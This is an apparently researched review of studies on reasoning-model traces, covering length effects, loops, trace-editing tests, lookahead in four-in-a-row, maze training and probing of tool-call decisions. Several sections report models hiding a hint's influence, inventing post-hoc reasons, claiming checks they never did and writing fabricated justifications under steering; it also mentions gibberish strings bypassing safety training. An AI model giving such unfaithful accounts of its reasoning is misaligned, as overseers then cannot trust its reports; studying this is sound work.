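Checking answers could help a model on hard problems and hurt it on trivial ones. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model that checks its work changes 10% of its right answers to wrong ones and corrects 40% of its wrong ones. If its accuracy starts at 50%, it rises to 50 − 5 + 20 = 65%. If it starts at 98%, it falls to 98 − 9.8 + 0.8 = 89%. The break-even point is 80%. The rates must also vary with the question, because models start with high accuracy on GSM8K too and don't decline there. Distractors may matter because they give a model a reason to doubt a correct answer.

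Gema and colleagues' logic puzzles show how hard it is to prove that revision causes errors. The study used 200 "zebra puzzles", in which a solver uses clues to work out facts such as who lives where and who has which job. The largest had an 8 × 8 grid. At about 100 tokens per cell, a direct solution takes roughly 6,400 tokens, well within the 16,000-token reasoning limit.

At natural length, accuracy fell as reasoning grew longer in Claude Opus 4, o3 and R1. The shortest traces worked through the clues in order, while the longest tried one hypothesis after another and kept questioning earlier deductions. Results were much less consistent in the controlled design. R1's accuracy still fell with longer reasoning, but Claude Opus 4's rose, fell and then recovered. Results for o3 were mostly noisy, though its accuracy improved on the 8 × 8 puzzles, which were the largest and the only ones without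 distracting clues.

Gema and colleagues suggest that models allocate their own reasoning badly and that setting a budget from outside helps correct this. But the results would look much the same if models wrote more because they had already made a wrong deduction and were trying to recover. The zebra puzzle results don't show which explanation is right for Claude Opus 4 and o3.

Someone choosing among answers may not need to know whether length causes errors. Zeng and colleagues proposed sampling several answers and taking their length into account when counting votes. If short answers to the same question are more often right, giving them more weight works even when length is only a symptom of error. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) reaches the related conclusion that extra computation works best when it produces varied, relevant attempts and there is a reliable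 way to judge them. Otherwise, it may only amplify a mistake.

### Capping the reasoning

A more direct test is to stop a model partway through its reasoning and make it answer. Gong and colleagues did this in their study of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want or feel. In the HiToM benchmark, some characters lie, and the questions have up to four layers of belief. "Where does Anna think the ball is?" has one layer, and "Where does Ben think Anna thinks the ball is?" has two.

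| Model | Setting | HiToM score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | thinking off | 0.558 |
| Qwen3-8B | thinking on, stopped at 1,500 tokens | 0.706 |
| Qwen3-8B | thinking on, no such cap | 0.481 |
| o3 | lowest effort | 0.838 |
| o3 | highest effort | 0.693 |

Qwen3-8B did best with a moderate amount of reasoning. Step-by-step prompting also helped models without extended reasoning, raising DeepSeek-V3's score from 0.665 to 0.723.

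However, Gong and colleagues limited output to 2,048 tokens where they could adjust the setting, which seriously complicates these results. If that limit covered the reasoning, it would have cut off long traces before the model gave an answer. At about four characters per token, the limit is roughly 8,000 characters, close to the length at which R1's errors peak. Stopping Qwen3-8B at 1,500 tokens may then have helped largely by ensuring that it gave an answer. The 2,048-token limit could also have lowered o3's score at high effort.

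Results on the other two tests were more mixed. Every reasoning model beat its standard counterpart on ToMBench, which covers a broad range of mental states, but scored lower than its counterpart on ToMATO, which uses conversations. Capping Qwen3-32B at 1,000 tokens raised its ToMATO score from 0.714 to 0.728, still just below the 0.732 it scored with thinking off. Changing the effort level of OpenAI's models made almost no difference on either test.

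HiToM's multiple-choice format also caused some of the difficulty. R1 and Qwen3-8B with thinking on improved markedly when Gong and colleagues removed the answer options. The traces suggest that the models had been looking for the option that best matched the story instead of working out who believed what.

Thinking seems to help on some of the hardest questions and hurt on others. Of the questions with four layers of belief, Qwen3-32B answered 58 correctly whether thinking was on or off, 49 only with it on, and 39 only with it off. Some of this difference may be chance, but it suggests that a single cap on thinking for all questions would lose some correct answers while gaining others.

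### Loops

Sometimes longer reasoning adds nothing because the model is repeating itself. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (ICML 2026) reports that open reasoning models often get stuck in loops at low temperature, a setting at which they nearly always pick the most probable next token. Models loop more on harder problems, and larger models loop less. Small models trained to copy a larger model's outputs can loop often even when the larger model rarely does.

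The researchers trained models on an artificial task, finding a route through a graph, and identified two mechanisms. They call the first risk aversion. When the step that would make progress is hard to learn and an easy step back is available, the model gives the step back a higher probability. Suppose it gives the step back 60% and the useful step 40%. At zero temperature, it goes back every time and never escapes the loop. With sampling at these probabilities, it needs 2.5 tries on average to take the useful step, so it escapes, but the trace is still longer than necessary.

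The second mechanism appears even when no step is hard to learn. When several steps are equally good, a transformer tends to repeat the same small errors each time it returns to a similar point, so it keeps favouring the same few steps instead of spreading its choices evenly. Raising the temperature reduces both kinds of loop but doesn't correct these learning errors, so the researchers consider it a stopgap and recommend changes to training.

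Repetitive loops may have affected the theory-of-mind results, because Gong and colleagues set the temperature to 0 wherever they could, and models are more likely to loop at low temperatures. Stopping a looping model at 1,500 tokens would improve its score without showing that ordinary long reasoning is harmful. This objection applies less to the counting results, because Gema and colleagues used a temperature of 1.0 for Claude and OpenAI models and 0.6 for open models.

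### Simple questions about pictures

Extra reasoning can also be harmless but of little help. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. They chose questions that at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had got wrong. For one question, models had to look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those at the front with no steam rising from them.

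The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions in Humanity's First Exam correctly on a single try. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of all the models' wrong answers. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that 31% of wrong answers involved a position, direction or path in an image, and 23% involved miscounting objects.

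Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning improved accuracy far less on visual questions than on text and symbolic ones. This is likely because the reasoning can only use what the model has extracted from the image. If the model misses one mug in a picture of several, it may count the others carefully and still get the wrong total. On text questions, the model can return to the full wording in the prompt. The gains on text also show that more reasoning can help with simple questions, at least when they contain no added distractors.

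The exam's stricter score suggests that many of the remaining errors are not random. The questions come in groups of four close variants. According to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026), a model passes a group only if it answers all four correctly on four attempts each. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right on 97.8% of single attempts. If its errors were independent, it would get all 16 answers right in only about 70% of groups (0.978¹⁶). It passed 92.4%, so its errors must be concentrated in a few groups, where asking again will often produce another wrong answer.

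## Editing the written reasoning to see whether it determines the choice

To test whether the written reasoning affects the answer, an experimenter can delete or alter part of a trace, return it to the model as the model's own writing, and have it answer again. Turning thinking on and off can't isolate the effect of the text, because it also changes the amount of computation. If many answers change after the edit, the original passage was influencing them, but if hardly any do, the model could reach the same answers without it.

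### Early tests

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, ran an early version of this test on an assistant with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The assistant was not a reasoning model, and its chains of thought averaged only four sentences. The team edited them in four ways:

- cutting the chain off after each sentence and asking for an answer
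- putting a mistake into one sentence and letting the model continue from there
- replacing the whole chain with dots
- rewording the start of the chain and letting the model continue

In one question, 30% of an imaginary population own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and correctly chose 7.2%. When the team changed 24% to 20% in the chain of thought, the model used the altered figure, even though the question still gave 24%. It calculated 6%, which wasn't an option, and chose 4.67%, although 7.2% was slightly closer.

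The chain mattered much more for some tasks than for others. The third column below gives the share of answers that changed when the team cut the chain short, averaged over the cutting points.

| Task | Accuracy without → with chain | Answers changed by cutting |
|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% → 43% | 44% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% → 43% | 26% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 71% → 66% | 12% |
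| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% → 96% | 2% |

The figure for ARC Easy is low partly because the questions were easy enough for the model to get 96% of them right without a chain. On LogiQA, the chain influenced more answers than on any other task except algebra, yet accuracy rose by only one point, which shows that written reasoning can determine a choice without improving it.

Putting dots in place of the reasoning did not improve accuracy, as in Wei and colleagues' earlier control, and rewording the reasoning made little difference. In this model, the benefit seems to have come from the content of the reasoning rather than from extra computation or exact phrasing. On most tasks, though, larger models depended less on their written reasoning.

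### Why an unchanged answer proves little

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) gives the scoring rule for the version of the test with dots:

faithfulness = 1 if the answer changes when "..." replaces the chain, and 0 if it doesn't

A score of 0 is ambiguous because the model may have followed its written reasoning on a sum that it could also do without writing anything.

Repetition in long traces adds another difficulty. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that editing a single step rarely had a meaningful effect, and attributes this to the model's ability to recover the answer from the other steps. If the model keeps writing after the edit, it may also put the removed idea back. *Thought Branches* (2025) therefore measures an idea's resilience, which is how many times an experimenter has to remove it before it stops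 reappearing.

Another method is to replace a sentence instead of deleting it. The experimenter has the model write many alternative continuations from that point and compares their final answers with those that follow the original sentence. *Thought Anchors* (2025) did this with two small models trained on R1's outputs. Replacing sentences that set out a plan or dealt with uncertainty shifted the answers more than replacing calculations or recalled facts.

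Experimenters can also add text to the reasoning trace. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) placed a hint at the start of the trace and let the model continue as though it had written the hint itself. The question stayed the same, so any systematic change in the answers came from the hint. When a model left out something it would normally have included, the experimenters asked it why. As the title indicates, the models did not disclose the hint's influence.

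### A tournament of four-in-a-row

In the most detailed study of this kind, *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had 27 models play four-in-a-row on a board with four rows and nine columns. Players take turns putting a piece on any empty square, and the first to get four in a line wins. The game is less common online than chess, so a model is less likely to have memorised good moves. Psychologists have also studied how people plan in it.

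Each pair of models played four games, for a total of 1,404. Thirteen models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, returned only summaries of their reasoning, so the team analysed 9,696 traces from the other 14.

GPT-5 turned the moves discussed in each trace into a search tree. The first level contains the model's possible moves, the second contains the opponent's possible replies, the third contains the model's answers to those replies, and so on. Suppose a model writes that it could play at (2,4) or (0,3), and that the opponent might reply to (2,4) at (1,3) or (2,2). The tree's breadth, the number of first-level moves, is two. Its depth, the number of levels, is also two.

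To check the extraction, a person transcribed 140 traces by hand. GPT-5 got the depth right in 98.6% of them and the entire tree right in 75%, and most of the faulty trees were nearly correct. It missed about 3% of first-level moves and 16% of fourth-level moves, and added false ones at similar rates. Tests of deep lookahead therefore use slightly noisier data than tests of first moves.

Models that wrote bigger trees won more often. The team also ran gpt-oss-120b at medium and high reasoning effort, and at high effort it searched more and won more. The model's weights were the same at both settings, so this is good evidence that extra reasoning improved its play. This doesn't prove that the bigger trees caused the improvement, because the model could also have used the longer trace to read the board more accurately.

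Breadth predicted a model's winning rate (p = 0.0025), but depth did not after Chen and colleagues controlled for breadth (p = 0.82). Because there were so few models, and breadth and depth tended to rise together, the analysis could easily have missed a moderate effect of depth. There was also little depth to measure, since the models looked an average of 1.78 moves ahead and about 70% of the moves in the hand-transcribed trees were candidates for the next turn.

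### Two rules for choosing a move

Writing down a possible future helps planning only if it affects the choice. Chen and colleagues tested this by comparing how well different rules predicted each model's moves from its own search trees.

The rules share a scoring function, h, which rates a board position for the player. It adds points for pieces near the centre and for lines the player could still complete, and subtracts points for the opponent's. The minimax rule starts at the ends of the tree and works back, assuming that each side picks what is best for itself:

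- V(position) = h(position) if the tree ends there
- V(position) = the highest V among the next positions if it is the player's turn
- V(position) = the lowest V among the next positions if it is the opponent's turn

The myopic rule looks only at the board straight after the player's own move:

V(move) = h(position just after the move)

In this invented tree, the player is considering two moves and has thought of two replies to each:

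| Move | h just after the move | h after each reply | Myopic value | Minimax value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 6 or −4 | 5 | −4 |
| B | 3 | 4 or 2 | 3 | 2 |

The myopic rule picks A because 5 is more than 3. The minimax rule picks B because the opponent's best reply leaves the player at 2 after B but at −4 after A.

A myopic player can still detect a threat that is already on the board, because the function h counts the opponent's lines. It ignores only what its trace predicts about later moves.

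To compare the rules with real choices, the team turned the values into probabilities:

chance of choosing a move = exp(V of that move) / sum of exp(V) over all the moves considered

In the example, the myopic rule gives A an 88% chance and the minimax rule gives it about 0.25%, so a player's choice of A would be strong evidence for the myopic rule. The team fitted the weights inside h separately for each rule and each model, so neither rule had to use weights that suited the other.

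A third rule mixes the two:

V(position) = (1 − γ) × h(position) + γ × (best or worst V among the next positions)

This is the myopic rule when γ is 0 and minimax when γ is 1. In the example, A is worth 5 − 9γ and B is worth 3 − γ, so the player switches to B once γ passes 0.25.

Thirteen models had enough usable moves for this analysis, and the myopic rule fitted each of them better than minimax did. On turns where only one of the two rules correctly predicted the model's move, it was the myopic rule 1,236 times and minimax 512 times. The fitted γ was close to zero for every model. In earlier research on people, by contrast, a rule that searches the tree predicted moves better than a myopic one.

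The result held up in two checks. When Chen and colleagues generated artificial choices from each rule, the fitting method identified the correct rule for 12 of the 13 models, whichever rule had generated the choices. They also replaced h with a more general function that made no assumptions about which patterns matter. The myopic rule still beat minimax every time, but γ did not fall to zero for three models. It was 0.21 for gpt-oss-120b at high effort, 0.23 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking and 0.44 for gpt-oss-120b at medium effort. A player with γ of 0.44 would choose B in the example, so the claim that models ignore their lookahead entirely is probably too strong for some of them.

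### Deleting a branch

A good fit is only a correlation, and the traces could still be post-hoc rationalisations. To test this, the team deleted parts of the traces, starting with those of Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking.

Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each paragraph by the candidate move it discussed, the future moves it mentioned and how far ahead those moves were. The team always removed the paragraphs that announced the final decision, since the model could otherwise copy them. They then closed the edited trace and had the model give its move almost immediately, so it had no room to write the missing ideas again.

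| Text removed from the trace | Moves changed |
|---|---|
| Final decision only | 2.1% |
| Final decision and the largest branch for a move it hadn't chosen | 1.2% |
| Final decision and the whole branch for the chosen move | 32.0% |
| As above, but with the shallow paragraphs put back | 4.1% |
| As above, but with deeper paragraphs put back too | 3.7% |

The shallow paragraphs mention only the model's own next move, not later replies. In two other reasoning models, removing the chosen move's whole branch changed 38.8% of moves in one and 60.2% in the other. Restoring only the shallow paragraphs reduced the share of changed moves to between 2.5% and 4.5% across all three models.

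The text about the chosen move clearly affected the choice. General damage to the trace can't explain the result, because removing a large branch about another move had almost no effect. But Qwen still chose the same move 68% of the time with its whole discussion of that move removed, so it could often find the move again from the board and the remaining text.

The deep lookahead hardly affected the model's final choice. A reader of the trace might take its careful analysis of three future moves as the reason for that choice, but a few sentences about the next move would have led to the same one.

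However, the deletions don't show that the lookahead was useless while the model was writing. The model might call a move strong in a shallow paragraph because it had just worked through the opponent's replies, and deleting those replies afterwards leaves that verdict in place. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to remove the lookahead as soon as it appeared and let the model continue reasoning without it.

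Acting on shallow analysis may also be sensible. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model's representation of the board could become less reliable with each imagined move, so giving weight to distant positions would make its choices worse. They also suggest that transformers may be bad at passing values back up a tree when the relevant text is scattered through a long trace.

All of this evidence comes from one small game, four-in-a-row. Nearly all the models with readable traces have open weights, and the strongest commercial models may use their lookahead differently. Some models can produce very long valid plans on planning benchmarks, but many of those tasks involve extending a single sequence of steps, whereas four-in-a-row requires comparing several possible futures against an opponent.

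The comparison with people is weaker evidence than the deletion results. Earlier researchers fitted a model to people's choices and estimated that people look four to six moves ahead, while Chen and colleagues counted the moves that language models wrote down. A language model might look further ahead than it writes, and the estimate for people depends on the fitted model.

### Training on the wrong traces

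In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) at Arizona State University trained models to write text unrelated to the problem, instead of removing text from a finished model's trace.

The task was to find a path through a maze on a 30 × 30 grid. A standard algorithm called A* solves such mazes by always exploring the square with the lowest value of:

f = steps taken so far + estimated steps to the goal

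A* can print a line each time it adds a square to its list or finishes with one. A program can check the resulting trace line by line, which no one can do with ordinary English. The team trained small transformers, with about 380 million parameters, on 500,000 mazes each. One learned from mazes and solutions alone, and another also learned from the A* trace for each maze. A third learned from the same mazes and correct solutions, but with the traces swapped so that each described the search of a different maze.

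| Training data | Same kind of maze | New kind, long corridors | New kind, open caves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Correct traces | 79.9% | 54.0% | 0.0% |
| Swapped traces | 83.3% | 52.6% | 11.7% |

The model trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, but it solved about as many mazes as the model trained on correct ones. When the team trained on mazes with loops instead, the model trained on swapped traces solved 89.1% of such mazes, compared with 56.2% for the model trained on correct traces. Mixing correct and swapped traces gave the worst results, which suggests that consistency in the traces helped more than correctness.

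Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct solutions did not fix the traces. In the model trained on correct traces for mazes with loops, accuracy on such mazes rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct solutions that came with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Reasoning models learn from a similar reward, so the same could happen to them.

A difference in training probably explains why swapped traces worked for the maze models, while Lanham found that dots don't help. The maze models had many thousands of training steps in which to learn to use irrelevant text, whereas Lanham's assistant had never learned to use a row of dots.

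This experiment shows that a trace can be useful without being correct. It doesn't show that models trained on correct traces ignore them, because training on irrelevant traces would itself teach a model to disregard their content. A smaller result addresses that question more directly. In about 8% of its traces, the model trained on correct traces followed the rules of A* all the way to the goal but then gave a different path as its answer.

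### The case against calling traces thoughts

Members of the same group had already objected to the term "reasoning traces". Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) go further in *Position*, arguing that such language does harm because it leads people to read a trace as an account of how the model reached its answer.

One of their examples is the "aha moment" that DeepSeek highlighted in its reasoning model. A person says "aha" after something has changed in her mind. They argue that no such change precedes a model's "aha", and that the next pass through the network differs only because the text is one token longer.

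They also cite their own question-answering experiments, in which models trained on wrong intermediate steps with right answers did better than models trained on right steps. Another group they cite found that a small model still improved a great deal after training on traces in which much of the arithmetic was wrong.

They propose, as a speculation, that a trace works like an addition to the prompt. It is useful if:

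P(correct answer | prompt + trace) > P(correct answer | prompt)

A trace can meet this condition without making sense to a reader. Research on bypassing safety training has shown that even strings of gibberish can change a model's behaviour. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that some passages in a trace may happen to describe real reasoning, but argue that users can't tell which ones and should check the answer instead.

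The argument about "aha" can support a different conclusion. If the text is all that carries over from one pass to the next, it must contain whatever the model needs to continue. *State over Tokens* (2025) develops this view and distinguishes how the model uses the tokens from how an English speaker reads them. The tokens store the state of a computation, which may or may not match their English meaning.

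*Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) provides some support for the view that the written reasoning affects the answer. When the researchers stripped chains of thought for tasks such as multiplication down to numbers and symbols, performance hardly changed. The models needed the intermediate results but not most of the words. In such cases a reader can still learn something from the trace by looking at the numbers rather than at how thoughtful the prose sounds.

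In four-in-a-row, the content of a few paragraphs affected the move, while longer passages that looked more like planning did not. This makes the warning about the word "thoughts" more convincing than the stronger claim that the content of a trace doesn't matter.

### Do small maze models represent large ones?

An obvious reply to the maze experiments is that a small network trained only on mazes may behave quite differently from a large model that has already learned English. Valmeekam and colleagues chose small models deliberately, because no one outside the leading companies knows what went into the training of a large one. But they also trained Qwen3-8B, an existing model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 mazes with traces in plain English:

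| Qwen3-8B | Same kind of maze | Long corridors | Open caves |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 1.3% | 1.3% | 14.5% |
| Solutions only | 99.7% | 78.2% | 61.5% |
| Correct traces | 100.0% | 99.3% | 53.4% |
| Swapped traces | 98.0% | 76.6% | 38.1% |

The researchers describe these results as largely consistent with the earlier ones, pointing to how much the model trained on swapped traces improved on the untrained model. But training on solutions alone brought as much improvement or more, so the swapped traces added nothing. Correct traces raised accuracy on the long corridors by more than 20 points. On the open caves, training with either kind of trace did worse than training without traces. The most surprising finding from the small models, that irrelevant text helps, therefore did not carry over to the larger one.

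Evidence from existing reasoning models also suggests that the content of the reasoning matters. *How Large Reasoning Models Solve Problems* studied gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on a version of the Tower of Hanoi that both models solved about 95% of the time at high effort. The researchers edited passages in which a model checked its own work, either correcting a faulty check or corrupting a sound one. Both kinds of edit affected whether the final solution was right. They would not have done so if the model had learned to use its trace only as filler.

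## Whether the choice is made before the reasoning is written

Editing a trace can show that a passage influenced the answer, but not when the model chose it. If the choice came first, the reasoning is post-hoc rationalisation, however careful it looks. Some researchers look for early choices by finding cases where a model gives reasons that can't be the real ones. Others try to detect the choice in a model's internal activity before it writes anything.

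### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

The simplest behavioural test is to ask a model the same question with and without a hint. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) added text to the prompt that suggested a particular answer. According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), this shifted the models' answers significantly, but their explanations did not mention the added text.

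Yanda Chen and colleagues applied the same idea to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Mirtaheri and Belkin cite that study in *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) among the evidence that DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet often fail to mention misleading hints. Reasoning models may still be more open about hints than standard models. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier test in which three reasoning models, including R1, were substantially more faithful, though the test used only one type of hint.

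Mirtaheri and Belkin compared three types of hint on Qwen3-8B, with thinking on, and on two standard models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B. The first was an expert's suggestion, and the second was a tag in the prompt that marked an option as correct. For the third, they inserted an answer as if the model had already given it, then asked the model to explain its reasoning. The third type changed the most answers and the tag changed the fewest. Hints worked better on common-sense questions than on algebra problems, perhaps because a model can check an algebra answer by calculating.

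*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful even if it doesn't mention a hint. For example, a model might rule out two options by reasoning, then use the hint to choose between the other two. A trace that left out the hint would be incomplete, but the reasoning that ruled out the first two options would still have helped produce the answer.

### Reversed questions

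Hints are artificial, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for rationalisation in ordinary questions. They wrote 4,834 pairs of yes-or-no questions. One question in a pair might ask whether film A came out later than film B, and the other whether film B came out later than film A, so the right answer is "yes" to one and "no" to the other. Each model answered every question ten times, reasoning step by step.

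They counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

- the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points
- across all questions of that type, the model leaned towards "yes" or "no" by at least 5 points
- the question with the lower accuracy was the one whose right answer went against that leaning

One pair of questions compared the Ajay River, in India, with the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered "no" in 198 of 200 runs. In one of those runs, it reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. When asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it wrongly answered "no" in 126 of 200 runs. This time it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents. That argument applies equally to the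 first question, but the model used it only where it supported another "no".

| Model | Type | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | standard | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | standard | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | standard | 6.54% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | standard | 2.09% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | thinking off | 1.84% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | standard | 0.45% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | reasoning | 0.37% |
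| Gemini 2.5 Pro | reasoning | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | thinking on, 1,024 tokens | 0.04% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet provides the cleanest comparison. Turning thinking on with a small budget cut the number of unfaithful pairs from about 89 to 2, but the model failed to commit to an answer at least once on 27.1% of the questions. With a budget of 64,000 tokens, that figure fell to 6.5% and the number of unfaithful pairs rose slightly. Arcuschin and colleagues found that in the longer traces, the model sometimes invented reasons for a "yes" or "no" on questions it had declined to answer in the shorter ones for lack of information.

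A pair can also look like rationalisation when the model has recalled different facts for each wording. If it recalls 1994 as a film's release date under one wording and 1996 under the other, each chain of thought may really determine the answer that follows it. In the eight models with at least 30 unfaithful pairs, a median of 52% of those pairs involved inconsistent facts and no change of argument, so this could explain about half the cases. It can't explain the median of 18% in which the facts stayed the same and only the argument changed.

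Arcuschin and colleagues see signs of a motive even in the inconsistent facts, because the model tends to get them right in one version and wrong in the other. This is weak evidence, because they selected pairs with this pattern. They also estimate that about 2% of the pairs are still ambiguous, which is more than the share they flagged for any reasoning model in the table. The rates for standard models such as GPT-4o mini are therefore much stronger evidence than the tiny rates for reasoning models.

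The team also found unfaithful reasoning behind correct answers to problems from the Putnam, a hard mathematics competition for undergraduates. One problem asks for which positive whole numbers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. With thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried one set of values for n = 2, which failed, and then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" had ruled out every n from 2 upwards. The answer was right, but the trace contained no such examination, so the model had probably guessed or remembered it. In all three pairs of models the team compared, the thinking version took such shortcuts less often.

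### Reading a choice from internal activity

As a model processes each token, every layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

chance of choice A = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b)

Here the h values are the activations, the w values are the weights, b is a constant, and σ turns the total into a probability. Researchers fit the weights on runs where they know what the model later chose, then test the probe on new runs.

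Researchers usually report the result as an AUC, which is the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen run that ended in choice A than to one that didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, used probes to predict whether a reasoning model would call a tool, such as a weather service, or reply without one. They tested Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B on two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL. Before the model wrote any reasoning tokens, the probes' AUC was above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three. It dropped about 5% of the way into the reasoning and returned to nearly 1 by the end. The probes' predictions at the start and end matched more than 80% of the time.

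### Pushing the choice

A probe can pick up information that the model never uses. To test whether the activity affects the choice, researchers change it, which they call steering. Esakkiraja and colleagues averaged the activations before runs that ended in a tool call and subtracted the average before runs that didn't. They then added a multiple of the difference, v, while the model was working:

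new activations = old activations + α × v

A positive α pushes the model towards calling a tool, and a negative α pushes it away from calling one. The table shows how often the strongest push in each direction changed the choice, on 100 problems each.

| Model and benchmark | Thinking | Choices changed, pushing away from a tool | Choices changed, pushing towards a tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | on | 49% | 62% |
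| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | off | 18% | 29% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | on | 26% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | off | 20% | 27% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | on | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | on | 58% | 79% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 7% to 79%, although the lowest figure at the strongest setting is 11%. As a control, the team pushed the activations in a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task. This changed no choices, so the effect didn't come just from disturbing the network.

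When steering changed the model's choice, the written reasoning often justified the new one. In one case, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it couldn't play music. With steering, it reasoned that the user might want the song, that the tool was for volume, and that the correct action was to set the volume to 100. In another case, steering pushed the model away from searching for a hair salon in Pleasanton. It wrote nearly three times as much as before, expressed doubt about whether the city needed a state, and ended by asking the user for more details.

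GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared the traces with and without steering. For Qwen3-4B on When2Call, their classifications matched in 58 of the cases where steering had produced a tool call. They classified 53 of these traces as containing invented facts or intentions, and the other five as acknowledging an obstacle and then dismissing it. Steering the model away from a tool call produced long hesitation more often.

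These traces look like rationalisation, but Qwen3-4B was easier to push with thinking on than with it off. If the reasoning only justified a choice that was already fixed, adding it shouldn't have made the choice easier to change. However, the team kept pushing while the model wrote its reasoning, so a longer trace gave the push more time to have an effect. The push may have distorted the reasoning, which then led to the wrong choice. An experimenter could rule this out by pushing only before the reasoning starts.

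### A predictable choice may not have been made yet

Anyone can tell from the last digits that 4,317 × 2,386 is even, without multiplying. In the same way, a probe may predict a model's choice from features of the prompt before the model has worked anything out.

This is a serious problem for the tool experiment. The prompt often makes it plain whether any tool suits the request. Esakkiraja and colleagues' BFCL test also combined a set of problems in which no tool fitted the request with a set of simple problems in which one did, so a probe could score well by learning which set a problem came from. A simple classifier given only the words of the prompt would show how much can be predicted from the wording alone, but their main results don't include this baseline.

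In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) had Qwen3-8B follow a group conversation and decide whether to speak up, for instance to correct a wrong deadline, or stay silent. To keep the probe from simply detecting the type of conversation, they compared cases within the same type.

| When the probe was applied | AUC |
|---|---|
| No probe, words of the prompt only | 0.631 |
| Before the reasoning | 0.664 |
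| 25% to 75% of the way through | 0.64–0.68 |
| End of the reasoning | 0.976 |

Before the reasoning began, a probe of the model's activity predicted its choice barely better than the words of the prompt did. Mendi and Bent also trained a version of the model to answer directly, and a probe predicted that version's choice from its activity on the prompt with an AUC of 0.997. The two versions have different weights, so they differ in more than whether they reason, but this result makes it unlikely that the probe missed an early choice in the reasoning model.

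Another probe predicted which of five kinds of help, such as a correction or a definition, the conversation needed. It was right 51% of the time before the reasoning began and 34% of the time by the end, compared with 20% by chance. The model therefore seems to have recognised the situation before deciding what to do about it.

The original model's behaviour supports this, since reasoning changed many of its choices, though not always for the better. Turning thinking on reduced how often it spoke when it should have stayed silent from 98.9% to 23.2%, but raised the share of useful moments it missed from 2.6% to 57.9%.

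The high score at the end is less informative, because by then the trace may already state the decision. The middle readings come from only 196 cases. On full conversations instead of short reconstructed ones, the probe also detected a modest early signal that the prompt's wording didn't explain.

A probe must beat a text-only baseline to show an early choice, but beating it isn't enough. Mendi and Bent's classifier relied on which words appeared in the prompt, so a probe could beat it just because the model captures more of the prompt's meaning than a list of its words does.

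### Answers that change midway

A more direct check is to cut the reasoning short and ask for an answer, as Lanham and colleagues did. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied this to reasoning models in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, asking for an answer before the first sentence of reasoning and after every sentence. The table shows how often the answer stayed the same throughout.

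| Task | Qwen3-4B | gpt-oss-20b, high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | 97.7% | 87.3% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 58.6% | 56.1% |
| Writing a search query | 53.5% | 74.7% |
| Questions with numerical answers | 19.4% | 9.9% |

According to the abstract, Qwen3-4B's answers changed in only 32% of cases on average, but the rate varied greatly by task. Most answers to numerical questions changed at least once. Tool choice had the fewest changes, so the tool experiment by Esakkiraja and colleagues may have tested a kind of decision for which reasoning matters unusually little.

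Datta and colleagues also found that Qwen3-4B wrote an average of 760 more tokens after its answer last changed. Many of these tokens may be unnecessary, but the answer might still have changed while the model was checking it, and only the full trace shows which change was the last.

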